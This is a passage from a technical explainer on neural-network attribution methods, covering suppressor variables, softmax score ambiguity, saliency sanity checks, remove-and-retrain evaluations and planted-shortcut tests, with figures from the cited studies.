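The model that prices houses at 2,000 dollars per square metre plus 15,000 dollars for a garden makes the same predictions if floor area is measured in square feet. Its coefficient for floor area, however, drops to about 186 dollars, while the garden's coefficient stays at 15,000. Gradients in a network also depend on units. If someone multiplies a feature by ten and divides the first-layer weights on it by ten, every output stays the same, but the derivative for that feature falls to a tenth of its old value.

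The size of a coefficient depends on the scale of its feature, so statisticians often multiply each coefficient by the feature's standard deviation. This gives the change in the prediction for a typical change in the feature. One can do the same with a gradient. Contributions don't depend on the feature's scale, so they don't need this correction.

The pixels of a photograph share one unit, so the problem is milder for images than for tables that mix ages, incomes and blood pressures. But some pixels vary much more than others. In images of handwritten digits, the corners are almost always black, so a large derivative there describes the effect of a change that rarely occurs.

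### Features that move together

Suppose x1, x2 and the target are always equal in the training data. A linear model a·x1 + b·x2 predicts the target perfectly whenever a + b = 1, so the data determine the sum of the coefficients but not their individual values.

With gradient descent, the starting weights determine how the total weight is split between a and b. Each step changes a and b by the same amount because the two features are identical, so a − b stays constant. If training starts at a = 0.3 and b = −0.5, it ends at 0.9 and 0.1. If it starts at 0 and 0.6, it ends at 0.2 and 0.8. A penalty on the squared weights would lead to 0.5 and 0.5. These models make the same predictions on every training example, but ranking the features by gradient gives a different result for each model.

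Real features are seldom identical, but strong correlation has a similar effect. In a linear regression with two features whose correlation is ρ, the variance of each estimated coefficient is 1/(1 − ρ²) times what it would be without the correlation, or about 50 times for ρ = 0.99. Neighbouring pixels are often nearly equal, so the data may constrain the slope for any single pixel only weakly, and the sum of the slopes over a patch much more strongly. This may be one reason attributions vary between networks that differ only in their random seed.

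The gradient still describes each network correctly. A network with weights of 0.9 on x1 and 0.1 on x2 responds more to a change in x1 alone than to an equal change in x2 alone, but this does not show that x1 is more informative than x2.

### Suppressor variables

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe a more surprising case. Imagine two channels of a brain recording. The first measures the signal of interest plus a disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and the second measures only the disturbance:

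x1 = signal + noise

x2 = noise

Suppose a linear model predicts a signal from two channels, where x1 is the signal plus noise and x2 is the same noise alone. The best model is x1 − x2, with weights of 1 and −1, because the subtraction removes the noise. If the signal is 1 and the noise is 3, then x1 is 4, x2 is 3, and the difference is 1. The second channel is unrelated to the signal, but its weight is as large in magnitude as the first channel's. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

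The gradient of this model is (1, −1) everywhere. Measuring contributions instead of sensitivities does not help, since gradient times input gives 4 and −3 for the readings above.

A suppressor can even have the largest weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the class and the second a correlation of only 0.04. The best classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, which raises the correlation to 0.92. Units account for part of this, because the second channel varies much less than the first. Multiplying each weight by its channel's standard deviation reduces the suppressor's weight to about 0.43 times the other's, but standardising in this way cannot bring it to zero.

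Haufe and colleagues illustrate the danger with a surgeon who uses a classifier's weights to decide where to cut. The classifier may assign a large weight to a region unrelated to the brain function in question and a small weight to a region involved in it.

### Which methods credit the suppressor?

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what many explanation methods do in a case like this. Their data have two classes, labelled 1 and −1. The first feature is the label plus noise, and the second is pure noise that has a correlation of c with the noise in the first. If s1 and s2 are the standard deviations of the two noises, the best linear classifier has weights in the ratio

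w2/w1 = −c·s1/s2

The suppressor's weight is zero only if the noises are uncorrelated.

In a linear model, the plain gradient, the deconvnet and guided backpropagation return these weights, so they assign importance to the suppressor. LIME returns values approximately proportional to them. Integrated gradients gives the suppressor w2(x2 − x′2), which is nonzero unless the suppressor's value equals the baseline. (The paper prints a formula with squared values, but the conclusion is the same.) SHAP also assigns importance to the suppressor, as do two methods that don't use slopes: shuffling a feature's values to see how much the error grows, and removing the feature.

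A few methods give the suppressor, x2, an attribution of exactly zero. One of them averages the model's output over all cases with the same value of a feature and checks whether the average changes with that value. x2 alone carries no information about the class, so the average output is the same for every value of x2. All the methods that give x2 zero use the statistics of the training data as well as the model. Using those statistics is not sufficient, though, because a version of SHAP that takes the correlations into account still gives x2 a nonzero attribution.

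Wilming and colleagues count this as a failure because they propose that a feature is important only if it is statistically associated with the target. They call this definition tentative and studied only a linear problem with two features. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), an earlier simulation study, also found that many methods could not rule out suppressors, but it notes that the effect of suppressors in practice is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields.

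### Patterns instead of weights

Haufe and colleagues distinguish between a filter and a pattern. The filter is the set of weights that extracts the signal from the data. The pattern describes how strongly the signal appears in each channel. For a linear model with one output f(x), the pattern is

a_j = cov(x_j, f(x)) / var(f(x))

In the two-channel example, the output is the signal. The first channel varies one for one with the signal, and the second does not vary with it, so the pattern is (1, 0).

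Researchers can apply the formula to any model's predictions. *Translating phenotypic prediction models from big to small anatomical MRI data* applies it to predictions built on a convolutional network for brain scans, by computing the covariance between the predicted cognitive test score and the brightness of each point in the scan. Worse predicted scores went with more grey matter shrinkage and larger ventricles, in line with earlier research on ageing.

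In *Learning how to explain neural networks*, Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) extend the idea to every unit of a deep network. They point out that the direction of the noise largely determines the weights. If the proportions in which noise enters the channels change, the weight vector must change direction to cancel it, even if the signal stays the same.

Their first method, PatternNet, works in three steps:

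1. Run the network on many training images and record the inputs and output of each unit.
2. Estimate a pattern for each unit from the covariance between its inputs and its output. For units with a ReLU, estimate it from the cases in which the unit is on.
3. Backpropagate as usual, but with the patterns in place of the weights.

The result is a picture of the signal the network detected. The second method, PatternAttribution, uses the product of weight and pattern in the backward pass. In the two-channel example, the products are 1·1 and −1·0, so the suppressor gets zero attribution.

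To test the patterns on VGG-16, Kindermans and colleagues subtracted each unit's estimated signal from its input and measured how well a linear formula could still recover the unit's output from the remainder. A good estimate leaves little to recover. The weights did reasonably well in the first layer, but in higher layers they were not much better than random directions. The learned patterns did much better in every layer. The comparison favours the patterns because the researchers derived them from the same criterion, although they tested them on new images.

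A second test did not have this advantage. The researchers replaced patches of 9 by 9 pixels with their average colour, starting with the patches that each method ranked highest. The network's confidence fell fastest with PatternAttribution. But the simpler version, which estimates one pattern from all cases without separating those in which the ReLU is on, did worse than using the weights. The formula from linear models evidently needs adjustment for deep networks.

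### What the model uses and what the data contain

One can reply that the model does use x2, since its output changes from 1 to 4 if the heartbeat sensor fails and reads 0 instead of 3. An attribution of zero would mislead an engineer who needs to know which sensors to maintain. The weight of −1 describes the model correctly, and it misleads only someone who takes it to show where the signal is. Kindermans and colleagues make a similar distinction when they write that the gradient "tells us how to extract the signal, not what the signal is".

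The pattern has the opposite weakness, because it can credit a feature that the model ignores. Suppose x2 is again a copy of x1, and the model's output is simply x1. Changing x2 alone has no effect on the output, but x2 has the same covariance with the output as x1 does. With the variances of the signal and of the copied feature set to 1, the two cases compare as follows:

| Case | Model | Gradient | Pattern |
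|---|---|---|---|
| x2 is a suppressor | x1 − x2 | 1, −1 | 1, 0 |
| x2 is an unused copy of x1 | x1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both columns are correct. The gradient describes the function, and the pattern describes how the data vary with the function's output. Haufe and colleagues show that for ordinary least squares, one can compute the pattern from the target instead of the model's predictions, so the pattern is a fact about the data that holds even if no one fits the model. The surgeon needs the pattern, while someone checking whether a loan model responds to an applicant's postcode needs the gradient or a direct test of the model.

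### Class scores are not unique

A softmax classifier can produce the same probabilities from many sets of scores, whereas a linear regression has only one set of coefficients for each function. Adding the same quantity to every class's score S_k multiplies every exp(S_k) by the same number, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. This quantity may depend on the input.

Take two classes with the scores

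S1 = 2x1 and S2 = 0

and add −2x1 + 5x2 to both:

S1 = 5x2 and S2 = −2x1 + 5x2

The difference S1 − S2 is 2x1 in both versions, so they give the same probabilities. At the input (1, 1), for example, both give the first class a probability of 0.881. But the gradient of the first score changes from (2, 0) in the first version to (0, 5) in the second, so the only variable that appears to matter switches from x1 to x2.

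Multinomial logistic regression, the standard linear model for several classes, has the same ambiguity. Statisticians usually remove it by setting one reference class's coefficients to zero. Each remaining coefficient then describes the log-odds of a class against the reference class. Many saliency methods use the gradient of a single class score without such a convention.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, conclude that individual class scores and their gradients are meaningless on their own. The usual training loss cannot determine these scores, because it depends only on the probabilities. Adding a penalty on large weights can determine them, but the choice then comes from the penalty and not from the data. In the two-class example, the penalty would favour the scores x1 and −x1 over 2x1 and 0.

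The ambiguity is easy to exploit. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, altered the image classifier VGG19 by adding the same term to all its class scores. The term was ten times the sum of the activations in the top left position of the last pooling layer. The network's probabilities did not change, but Grad-CAM heatmaps computed from the scores for a football, a maze and a dog all moved to the top left corner. Heatmaps computed from the probabilities did not move. Lerma and Lucas added the term by hand, so the experiment does not show how large a shared term ordinary training leaves in the scores.

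The remedy is to differentiate something that the shared term cannot affect. The probability is one candidate, but its gradient shrinks as the classifier becomes certain. The difference between two scores avoids this. Its gradient is (2, 0) at every input in both versions. With more than two classes, someone has to choose the comparison, since the reasons for "cat" rather than "dog" may differ from the reasons for "cat" rather than "car". One can also compare a class with all the others together, using its log-odds:

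log(P_c / (1 − P_c)) = S_c − log Σ_{k≠c} exp(S_k)

The shared term cancels here too, and the gradient does not vanish merely because P_c is close to 1.

Srinivas and Fleuret warn that gradients of the loss, which depends only on the probabilities, can also be unreliable, because a small, rapid oscillation can dominate the gradient while barely changing the loss. Unlike the shared term, this oscillation changes the loss slightly, and SmoothGrad can reduce it.

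### An implicit model of the data

If the gradients of class scores can be arbitrary, it is puzzling that they often highlight the object in a photograph. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a classifier contains an implicit model of what images look like. They treat the scores as defining a joint probability for an image x and a class i:

p(x, i) = exp(S_i(x)) / Z

Here Z is a constant that makes the total equal to 1. Dividing by the sum over all classes gives back the softmax formula, so this reading is consistent with the classifier's output. If all classes are equally common, it follows that

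∇S_i(x) = ∇ log p(x | i)

If a network's scores are read as an implicit model of the images in each class, the gradient of the score for class i points in the direction that would make the image more typical of that class. Adding the same image-dependent term to all the scores changes which images count as typical but not which class the network assigns to any image. On this account, a gradient looks sensible when the implicit model resembles the real distribution of images, which is separate from how the network tells the classes apart.

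To test this, they trained networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and varied how well the implicit model fitted the data. They used score matching, a technique that brings the gradient of a model's log-probability closer to that of the data. ("Score" in this name refers to that gradient, not to a class score.) The true gradient is unknown, but minimising its squared distance from the model's gradient is equivalent to minimising the average over the data of

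trace(H) + ½·‖∇S_i‖²

where H is the Hessian of S_i. Lowering the first term makes the score peak at real images, and lowering the second makes it flat there. Computing the trace exactly is expensive, so they estimated it from how much the score changes when one adds a little noise to the image.

They also trained a network with the opposite aim, which they call anti-score-matching, and another with only a penalty on large gradients. To judge the implicit models, they generated images by repeatedly changing the pixels to raise a class score, and counted how often a separate classifier recognised the intended class.

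| Network | Accuracy on test images | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Penalty on large gradients | 76.60% | 80.07% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |

Score matching lowered accuracy by almost six percentage points at this setting. With other settings, the network reached 75.37% accuracy, and the separate classifier recognised 85.64% of its images.

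The gradients changed as the hypothesis predicts. They looked clearest in the networks trained with score matching or the gradient penalty and noisiest in the one trained with anti-score-matching. The researchers then changed the pixels with the smallest gradients to the image's average colour. The networks with clearer gradients kept more of their accuracy, but this could mean that they tolerate altered images better. So the researchers used each of the four networks' gradients to choose which pixels to replace in the ordinary network's input. Gradients from the score-matching and gradient-penalty networks identified the ordinary network's unimportant pixels better than its own gradients did.

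That last result counts against reading the gradient of a class score as a description of one particular network. If another network's gradient performs better on this test, much of what makes a gradient useful here must come from the images, not from the network under study.

The evidence for the implicit model is more mixed. The gradient penalty did better than score matching in the main comparison, although it is not designed to model the data. The ordinary network's implicit model assigned higher probability to noisy images than to real ones, so it was a poor model of photographs. Srinivas and Fleuret leave open why ordinary training should produce even a partial match between the implicit model and the data.

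### Averages and significance tests

Statisticians have long worked with models whose slopes vary from case to case. In a logistic regression with a coefficient of 2, the slope of the predicted probability P is 2·P·(1 − P), which is 0.5 for a person with P = 0.5 and 0.095 for a person with P = 0.95. Statisticians often summarize these slopes by their mean over the sample, called the average marginal effect. For these two people it is about 0.30.

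The average marginal effect of a feature in a network is its gradient averaged over the data. Baehrens and colleagues did much the same when they ranked molecular substructures. Unlike SmoothGrad's average, this one is taken over real cases. It describes the model's behaviour across a population, but may not describe it well for any individual. Positive and negative slopes can also cancel, as they can in SmoothGrad.

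Horel and Giesecke (2019), in *Significance Tests for Neural Networks*, avoid the cancellation by squaring the slopes first:

λ_j = average of (∂f/∂x_j)² over the data

In a linear model, λ_j is the squared coefficient, so testing whether λ_j is zero is the usual test for a zero coefficient. For a network, the test requires working out how large λ_j could be by chance if the feature had no effect on the expected outcome.

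They tried the test on simulated data with eight features, each spread evenly between −1 and 1, and an outcome of

Y = 8 + X1² + X2·X3 + cos(X4) + exp(X5·X6) + 0.1·X7 + noise

X8 has no effect. The table compares the correct λ with the network's estimate for four of the features, and gives the share of 250 data sets in which each test found the feature significant.

| Feature | Correct λ | Estimated λ | Network test | Test in a linear regression |
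|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1.333 | 1.31 | 100% | 7% |
| X2 | 0.333 | 0.332 | 100% | 7% |
| X7 | 0.01 | 0.0101 | 100% | 100% |
| X8 | 0 | 0.000004 | 0% | 4% |

The linear regression reliably found only X7, the one feature with a straight-line effect. The network's gradients closely matched the correct values, including the coefficient of 0.1 for X7, whose square is 0.01. This is good evidence that gradients can serve as coefficients when a small network fits a smooth function with plenty of data (here, 100,000 examples). The significance test was more sensitive to method, as another way of calculating the chance distribution wrongly found X8 significant in 35% of the data sets.

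The theory covers only networks with one hidden layer and sigmoid-type units. It also assumes that every combination of feature values can occur, which rules out a feature that is an exact copy of another. The test still worked when Horel and Giesecke introduced correlations of up to 0.5 between features, but neighbouring pixels are often much more strongly correlated.

They also applied the test to 76,247 house sales in Merced County, California, after rescaling all 68 features to the same variance so that their slopes were comparable. All but four features were significant. λ was 1.640 for the previous sale price, 1.615 for the land area, and only 0.0566 for the house's floor area. Floor area matters to buyers, so its low λ may reflect correlation with other features, such as the tax assessment of the building. Testing for significance would not identify a suppressor either, because the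 expected outcome depends on x2 once x1 is known, and a correct test should therefore find x2 significant.

### Effects on the output and effects in the world

A coefficient is a causal effect only if further assumptions hold. If houses with gardens tend to be on quieter streets, and the model has no feature for noise, part of the 15,000 dollars is due to the quiet. Planting a garden at a house on a busy road would then raise its price by less than the coefficient suggests. The gradient of a network trained on the same sales would have the same problem, even if it were computed exactly.

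A gradient has a causal interpretation within the network. *Neural Network Attributions* (Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues, 2019) treats the network as a causal model in which the inputs cause the output. The effect of an intervention on one input is the resulting change in the output, so the partial derivative is the effect per unit of a tiny intervention. The argument assumes that the inputs don't cause one another.

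Their own method measures a feature's average causal effect. It sets the feature to a chosen value, averages the output over the values of the other features, and subtracts the average of this result over all the values the feature could take. They motivate it with the function f(a, b) = ab. With a baseline of (2, 2), integrated gradients attributes 3.5 to a at the input (3, 5) and 51 at (3, 100), although a rises from 2 to 3 both times. The difference correctly describes each case, since raising a by one unit adds more to the product when b is larger, but they find it misleading. The average causal effect of a is the same at both inputs because it is an average over the whole population, like the average marginal effect.

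The assumption that inputs don't cause one another often fails outside images. Suppose a model computes f = x1 + 3·x2, and each one-unit increase in x1 causes x2 to increase by two units. The derivative with respect to x1 is 1, but raising x1 by one unit in the world and rerunning the model would increase the output by 7.

Changing the model's output also doesn't necessarily change the outcome it predicts. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that treating a symptom need not affect the underlying condition, even though the symptom's value affects the model's output. In the brain recording, slowing the heartbeat would change x2 without changing the signal. It would also change x1 by the same amount, so the model's output would stay the same despite x2's weight of −1.

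## Do the maps show what the network has learned?

Researchers can check an explanation of a linear regression against the formula, but they have no such check for an image classifier. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) points out that nobody would need an attribution method if they already knew which pixels mattered. Researchers therefore test the maps indirectly. They destroy what the network has learned and see whether the map changes, remove the highlighted pixels and see whether accuracy falls, or plant a feature whose importance they know in advance. The results often conflict, partly because the tests don't all measure the same thing.

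### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, start from the minimal requirement that a map explaining what a network has learned should change when random weights replace the learned ones. The gradient of a linear model meets this requirement trivially because it equals the weights.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" took an Inception network trained on ImageNet and randomised its weights in 17 stages, starting next to the output and working back to the input. After each stage, it compared new maps with the originals. It also randomised one layer at a time, and repeated the tests on smaller networks for handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing.

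The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed. The maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers randomised. Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. A bird's outline remained visible in their maps after several stages, and the pixels kept much of their ranking by absolute value. But when the signs were included, the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

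The multiplication by the input explains the mixed result. If a fifth of the pixels in a digit image are white and the rest are exactly zero, multiplying the image by two unrelated random gradients gives two maps that are both zero outside the strokes. The top fifth of pixels by absolute value is therefore the same in both. Adebayo and colleagues ran a similar experiment with random vectors and found that the structure of the image dominated the product. The digit shape need not be a mistake in the attribution, since a black pixel contributes nothing relative to a black baseline in any network. But because random gradients produce the same shape, a digit-shaped map is not evidence that the network has learned to recognise digits.

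In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained networks on them until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Such a network can only guess on new images. The gradient and SmoothGrad maps differed substantially from those of a network trained on the true labels, and the Grad-CAM maps broke into disconnected pieces. Guided backpropagation still gave positive values to most of the digit. With integrated gradients and gradient times input, many signs changed but the digit remained easy to see.

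### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network or training data. Yet Adebayo and colleagues found that its output looks strikingly like some saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation. A person who expects a network to rely on the bird in an image will easily accept the bird's outline as an explanation.

Adebayo and colleagues use a one-layer network to show how a gradient can pick out edges without any learning. The network slides a filter of 3 by 3 weights over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. A pixel in the interior affects nine filter positions, and its derivative is the sum of the filter weights for the positions where the ReLU is on. In an evenly coloured area the ReLUs are all on or all off, so every pixel there has the same derivative. Near an edge some are on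 and others off, so the derivative differs from those of the surrounding pixels and the edge stands out even if the filter is random. They suggest, without proving it, that something similar happens in deeper networks.

### Does a similar map mean a bad method?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the outcome depends on the task. A network with random weights still passes on information about the shapes in an image. If the image contains only a digit, the random network's map and the correct map for the trained network may well both highlight it. The two maps would then look alike even if the method were perfect. ImageNet photographs may cause the same problem because they often have one centred object.

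They therefore designed tasks for which the correct map should look different from a random network's. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to identify the added shape and another the digit, both with 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second. In another task, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. A trained network reached about 77% accuracy, and its map covered only the relevant photograph. The plain gradient also produced the correct maps in these tasks.

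The researchers only judged example maps by eye, but this evidence is enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the trained weights altogether. The method's outputs still can't be relied on as coefficients, because it gives wrong slopes even for 1 − ReLU(1 − x1). Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones, since both methods pass on the new tasks.

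The outcome also depends on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied the test to three networks that find and label objects in photographs. They scored the changes in the maps by eye on 15 images, giving higher scores for greater sensitivity to the weights. Guided backpropagation scored 7 with the detector EfficientDet-D0, 5 with SSD and 1 with Faster R-CNN. Integrated gradients scored 7, 5 and 5, in the same order. Guided backpropagation scored 7 with EfficientDet-D0 because that network contains no ReLUs, so the altered rule never applies and the method returns the plain gradient.

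### How similar is similar?

The conclusion also depends on the measure of similarity. Many of these studies use the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns of brightness in two images. When Padmanabhan and colleagues randomised Faster R-CNN, the maps developed a checkerboard pattern. Their SSIM scores were fairly high because the pattern recurred, even though its centre had moved across the image.

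*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares the backward calculations instead of the maps. It describes the backward pass as a game in which two players trace routes from the output to the input, switching turns at every negative weight. The attribution of a pixel is a weighted count of the routes that end there, with the second player's routes subtracted. Different versions of the game give the plain gradient and αβ-LRP, a form of LRP that distributes positive and negative contributions separately.

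In three networks, randomising only the layers nearest the output changed the routes almost as much as randomising the whole network. Yet when the vision transformer ViT-B/16 was completely randomised, its αβ-LRP maps still had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the originals, ignoring signs. Adding up many routes at each pixel had hidden the change in the calculation. *Playing the Network Backward* accepts that this is still a failure of the map, which is all a user sees.

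The choice of method also affected which images seemed to fail. Across images, the similarity scores for gradient maps and αβ-LRP maps were at most weakly correlated (between −0.10 and 0.30), so an image whose gradient map barely changed did not reliably have an αβ-LRP map that barely changed.

### Removing pixels and retraining

If a map ranks pixels correctly, removing the top-ranked ones should reduce the network's accuracy most. But accuracy may fall just because an image full of grey holes is unlike the training images. Hooker and colleagues measured how large this effect can be, using a ResNet-50 that classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of each image with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore came from the images' unfamiliar appearance,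 since the remaining tenth of the pixels still held most of the information.

Their test, remove and retrain (ROAR), takes this into account:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the method under test.
2. Replace the top-ranked share, from 10% to 90%, with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered images and measure their accuracy on altered test images.

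A lower final accuracy indicates a better ranking. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 rankings on ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs, and trained five networks for every condition. They included two controls that don't use the network, a random ranking and an edge detector.

The plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than the random ranking, on all three collections and at every share of removed pixels. They also did no better than the edge detector. SmoothGrad did not beat the random ranking either, and when applied to the gradient and integrated gradients, it did worse than a single map. Two variants, SmoothGrad-Squared (also called SquareGrad) and VarGrad, did far better than the random ranking.

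Squaring the values of a single map improved its result slightly, from just worse than random to just better. Squaring moves large negative values from the bottom of a ranking to the top, so the signed maps may have done poorly partly because of how the test ranked their values. But squaring alone accounts for little of the advantage of averaging squared maps, and Hooker and colleagues don't explain the rest.

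### What retraining measures

Hooker and colleagues checked ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, of which only the first four carry information about the label:

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10, with the label 1 if z > 0

Here z determines the label, η is a disturbance common to all the features, ε is separate noise in each feature, and a is zero for the last twelve features. They deliberately used the worst ranking, which puts the twelve uninformative features first. When they removed those features without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, its accuracy stayed level until all twelve were gone. They take this as proof that retraining evaluates rankings correctly.

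However, the twelve features are suppressors, like the heartbeat channel in the brain recording. They contain the disturbance η, and the best linear model gives them weight to cancel it. The original model uses them, so it fails without them. A retrained model can work without them because it can cancel η by combining the other four. ROAR therefore tests whether the data contain a substitute for a feature, while the test without retraining shows which features this particular model depends on. A correct list of the model's coefficients would score badly on ROAR here.

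Redundancy causes the same discrepancy. If two pixels always have the same value, removing one doesn't reduce a retrained network's accuracy, however much the original network relied on it. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend looking at several levels of removal, since accuracy should drop sharply once the last copy is gone. They also acknowledge that the map explains the original network, not the retrained one. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are nearly equal, so a poor ROAR score is weak evidence that a gradient map is wrong about the network it was computed from.

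### Better scores for blurred maps

The shape of the removed area can also reveal what the image shows. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that this shape strongly affects the results. If a method removes exactly the pixels of a bird, a retrained network can recognise the bird from the shape of the hole. Their alternative, Remove and Debias (ROAD), reduces this leak by filling the holes with noisy estimates based on the rest of the image. It needs no retraining and uses up to 99% less computation.

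Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, describe another effect of shape. They compared two ways of removing part of a bird photograph at random, one pixel at a time or as a single rectangle, and retrained the network each time:

| Share removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Neither way uses the network, but the rectangle gets a far better score because a network can fill in a missing pixel from its neighbours but not a missing head. A method can therefore improve its score just by producing maps with large connected patches.

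To test this, Song and colleagues blurred the maps from several methods before ranking the pixels. Blurring doesn't use the network, so it can't add information about it. But it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three image collections, and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. Only Grad-CAM showed no clear gain, probably because its maps are already smooth.

They also prove that a score can improve while a map loses all its information about the network. Suppose the data have two features, each 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the label equals the first. The maps rank the first feature on top for a random half of the cases and the second on top for the other half, in line with what the network used. When the top feature is removed from each case, a new classifier can still reach 75% accuracy. If every map is replaced with a fixed one that ranks the first feature on top regardless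 of the network, accuracy falls to 50%, which counts as a better explanation.

This makes the older results look less reliable. Hooker and colleagues noticed that VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered over the image. This difference may explain some of the large advantage of VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar case on CIFAR-10. With integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels were removed, while Grad-CAM was among the best methods. The researchers suspected that Grad-CAM slightly outperformed their own method because its maps were smoother, and the difference disappeared when they smoothed their own maps.

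### Do larger gradients mark more useful pixels?

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, test one form of the coefficient assumption directly: that pixels with larger gradients matter more to the prediction than pixels with smaller ones. Instead of comparing the top-ranked pixels with random ones, they compare them with the bottom-ranked ones:

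DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with only the top k% of pixels − accuracy with only the bottom k%

A new network is trained for each of the two accuracies. A positive difference between them supports the assumption, a random ranking gives zero on average, and a negative difference means that the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful.

The values were positive for a small fully connected network on photographs of house numbers, but about as low as for a random ranking on pictures of clothing. They were negative for ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on ten broad classes of ImageNet whenever k was below 40%. Adversarially trained networks gave positive values on all four datasets, and stronger adversarial training gave higher ones.

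The negative values are striking, but this is another retraining test, so the shape of the retained area could have affected them. If the largest gradients cluster on the object and the smallest are scattered, a new network may get more information about the picture from the scattered pixels. Shah and colleagues recognise that such a test cannot be conclusive when nobody knows which features the network uses, so they also built a data set for which they knew this.

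### A digit and a decoy

Each BlockMNIST image has two squares, one above the other. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains a decoy, a box with diagonal lines that is the same for both classes. The digit is on top in half the images. Networks learned the task with 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the decoy left almost every prediction unchanged, so the networks did not need the decoy.

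The gradients of ordinary networks still highlighted both squares. Shah and colleagues suspected that the gradient for one image also marks places where the digit appears in other images, which they call feature leakage. To check, they made a version in which the digit is always on top, and the gradients of ordinary networks then highlighted only the digit. After adversarial training, the gradients highlighted only the digit even in the original version.

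A simpler data set shows what happens. Each input has ten numbers. One of the first five, chosen at random, equals the label, 1 or −1, and all the others are zero. The linear model

f(x) = x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5

classifies every input correctly, and its gradient is 1 for the first five features and 0 for the rest, whichever feature holds the label. A linear model can do nothing else. A network with a hidden layer could have a different gradient for each input, but Shah and colleagues found that trained networks with 10,000 hidden units also gave equal weight to all five. For infinitely wide networks, they prove that a classifier with the largest possible margin between the classes has gradients of equal size on the first five features and zero on the others.

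They conclude that such gradients grossly violate the assumption. The gradient of this linear model is still correct as a measure of sensitivity. If x3 holds the label and someone raises x1 from 0 to 1, the score does go up by 1. The gradient is wrong only as an explanation of which feature produced this particular score. Gradient times input identifies that feature correctly here, giving 1 to x3 and 0 to everything else. It helps less in BlockMNIST itself, because the decoy contains white pixels, where the product need not be zero.

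Adversarial training changes the function so that the two questions have the same answer. Training a network to withstand changes of up to 0.35 in each feature favors functions that ignore small values. For example, the function ReLU(x − 0.35) − ReLU(−x − 0.35) has a slope of 0 at x = 0 and a slope of 1 at x = 1 and x = −1. If a network applies this function to each of the first five features and adds the results, the gradient identifies the one feature that holds the label. The gradients of the robust networks in the experiment also identified that feature.

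### Planted shortcuts

Networks often learn shortcuts. One study found that a network for detecting hip fractures relied on the type of scanner. Attribution maps would be valuable if they revealed such faults before a hospital used the network. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether the maps do this by planting shortcuts in hand X-rays (used to estimate bone age), knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They altered the training images of one class in each dataset by adding a hospital tag, adding stripes or blurring the background.

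They verified that the networks had learned the shortcut by adding it to other images and counting how often the prediction switched to that class. A faulty network switched in more than 85% of cases, and a normal one in fewer than 10%. They then used SSIM to compare each map with an ideal one that highlights nothing but the shortcut. For the hospital tag, the results were:

| Images | Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
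|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | Relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands | Ignores the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Knees | Relies on the tag | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knees | Ignores the tag | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Dogs | Relies on the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs | Ignores the tag | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

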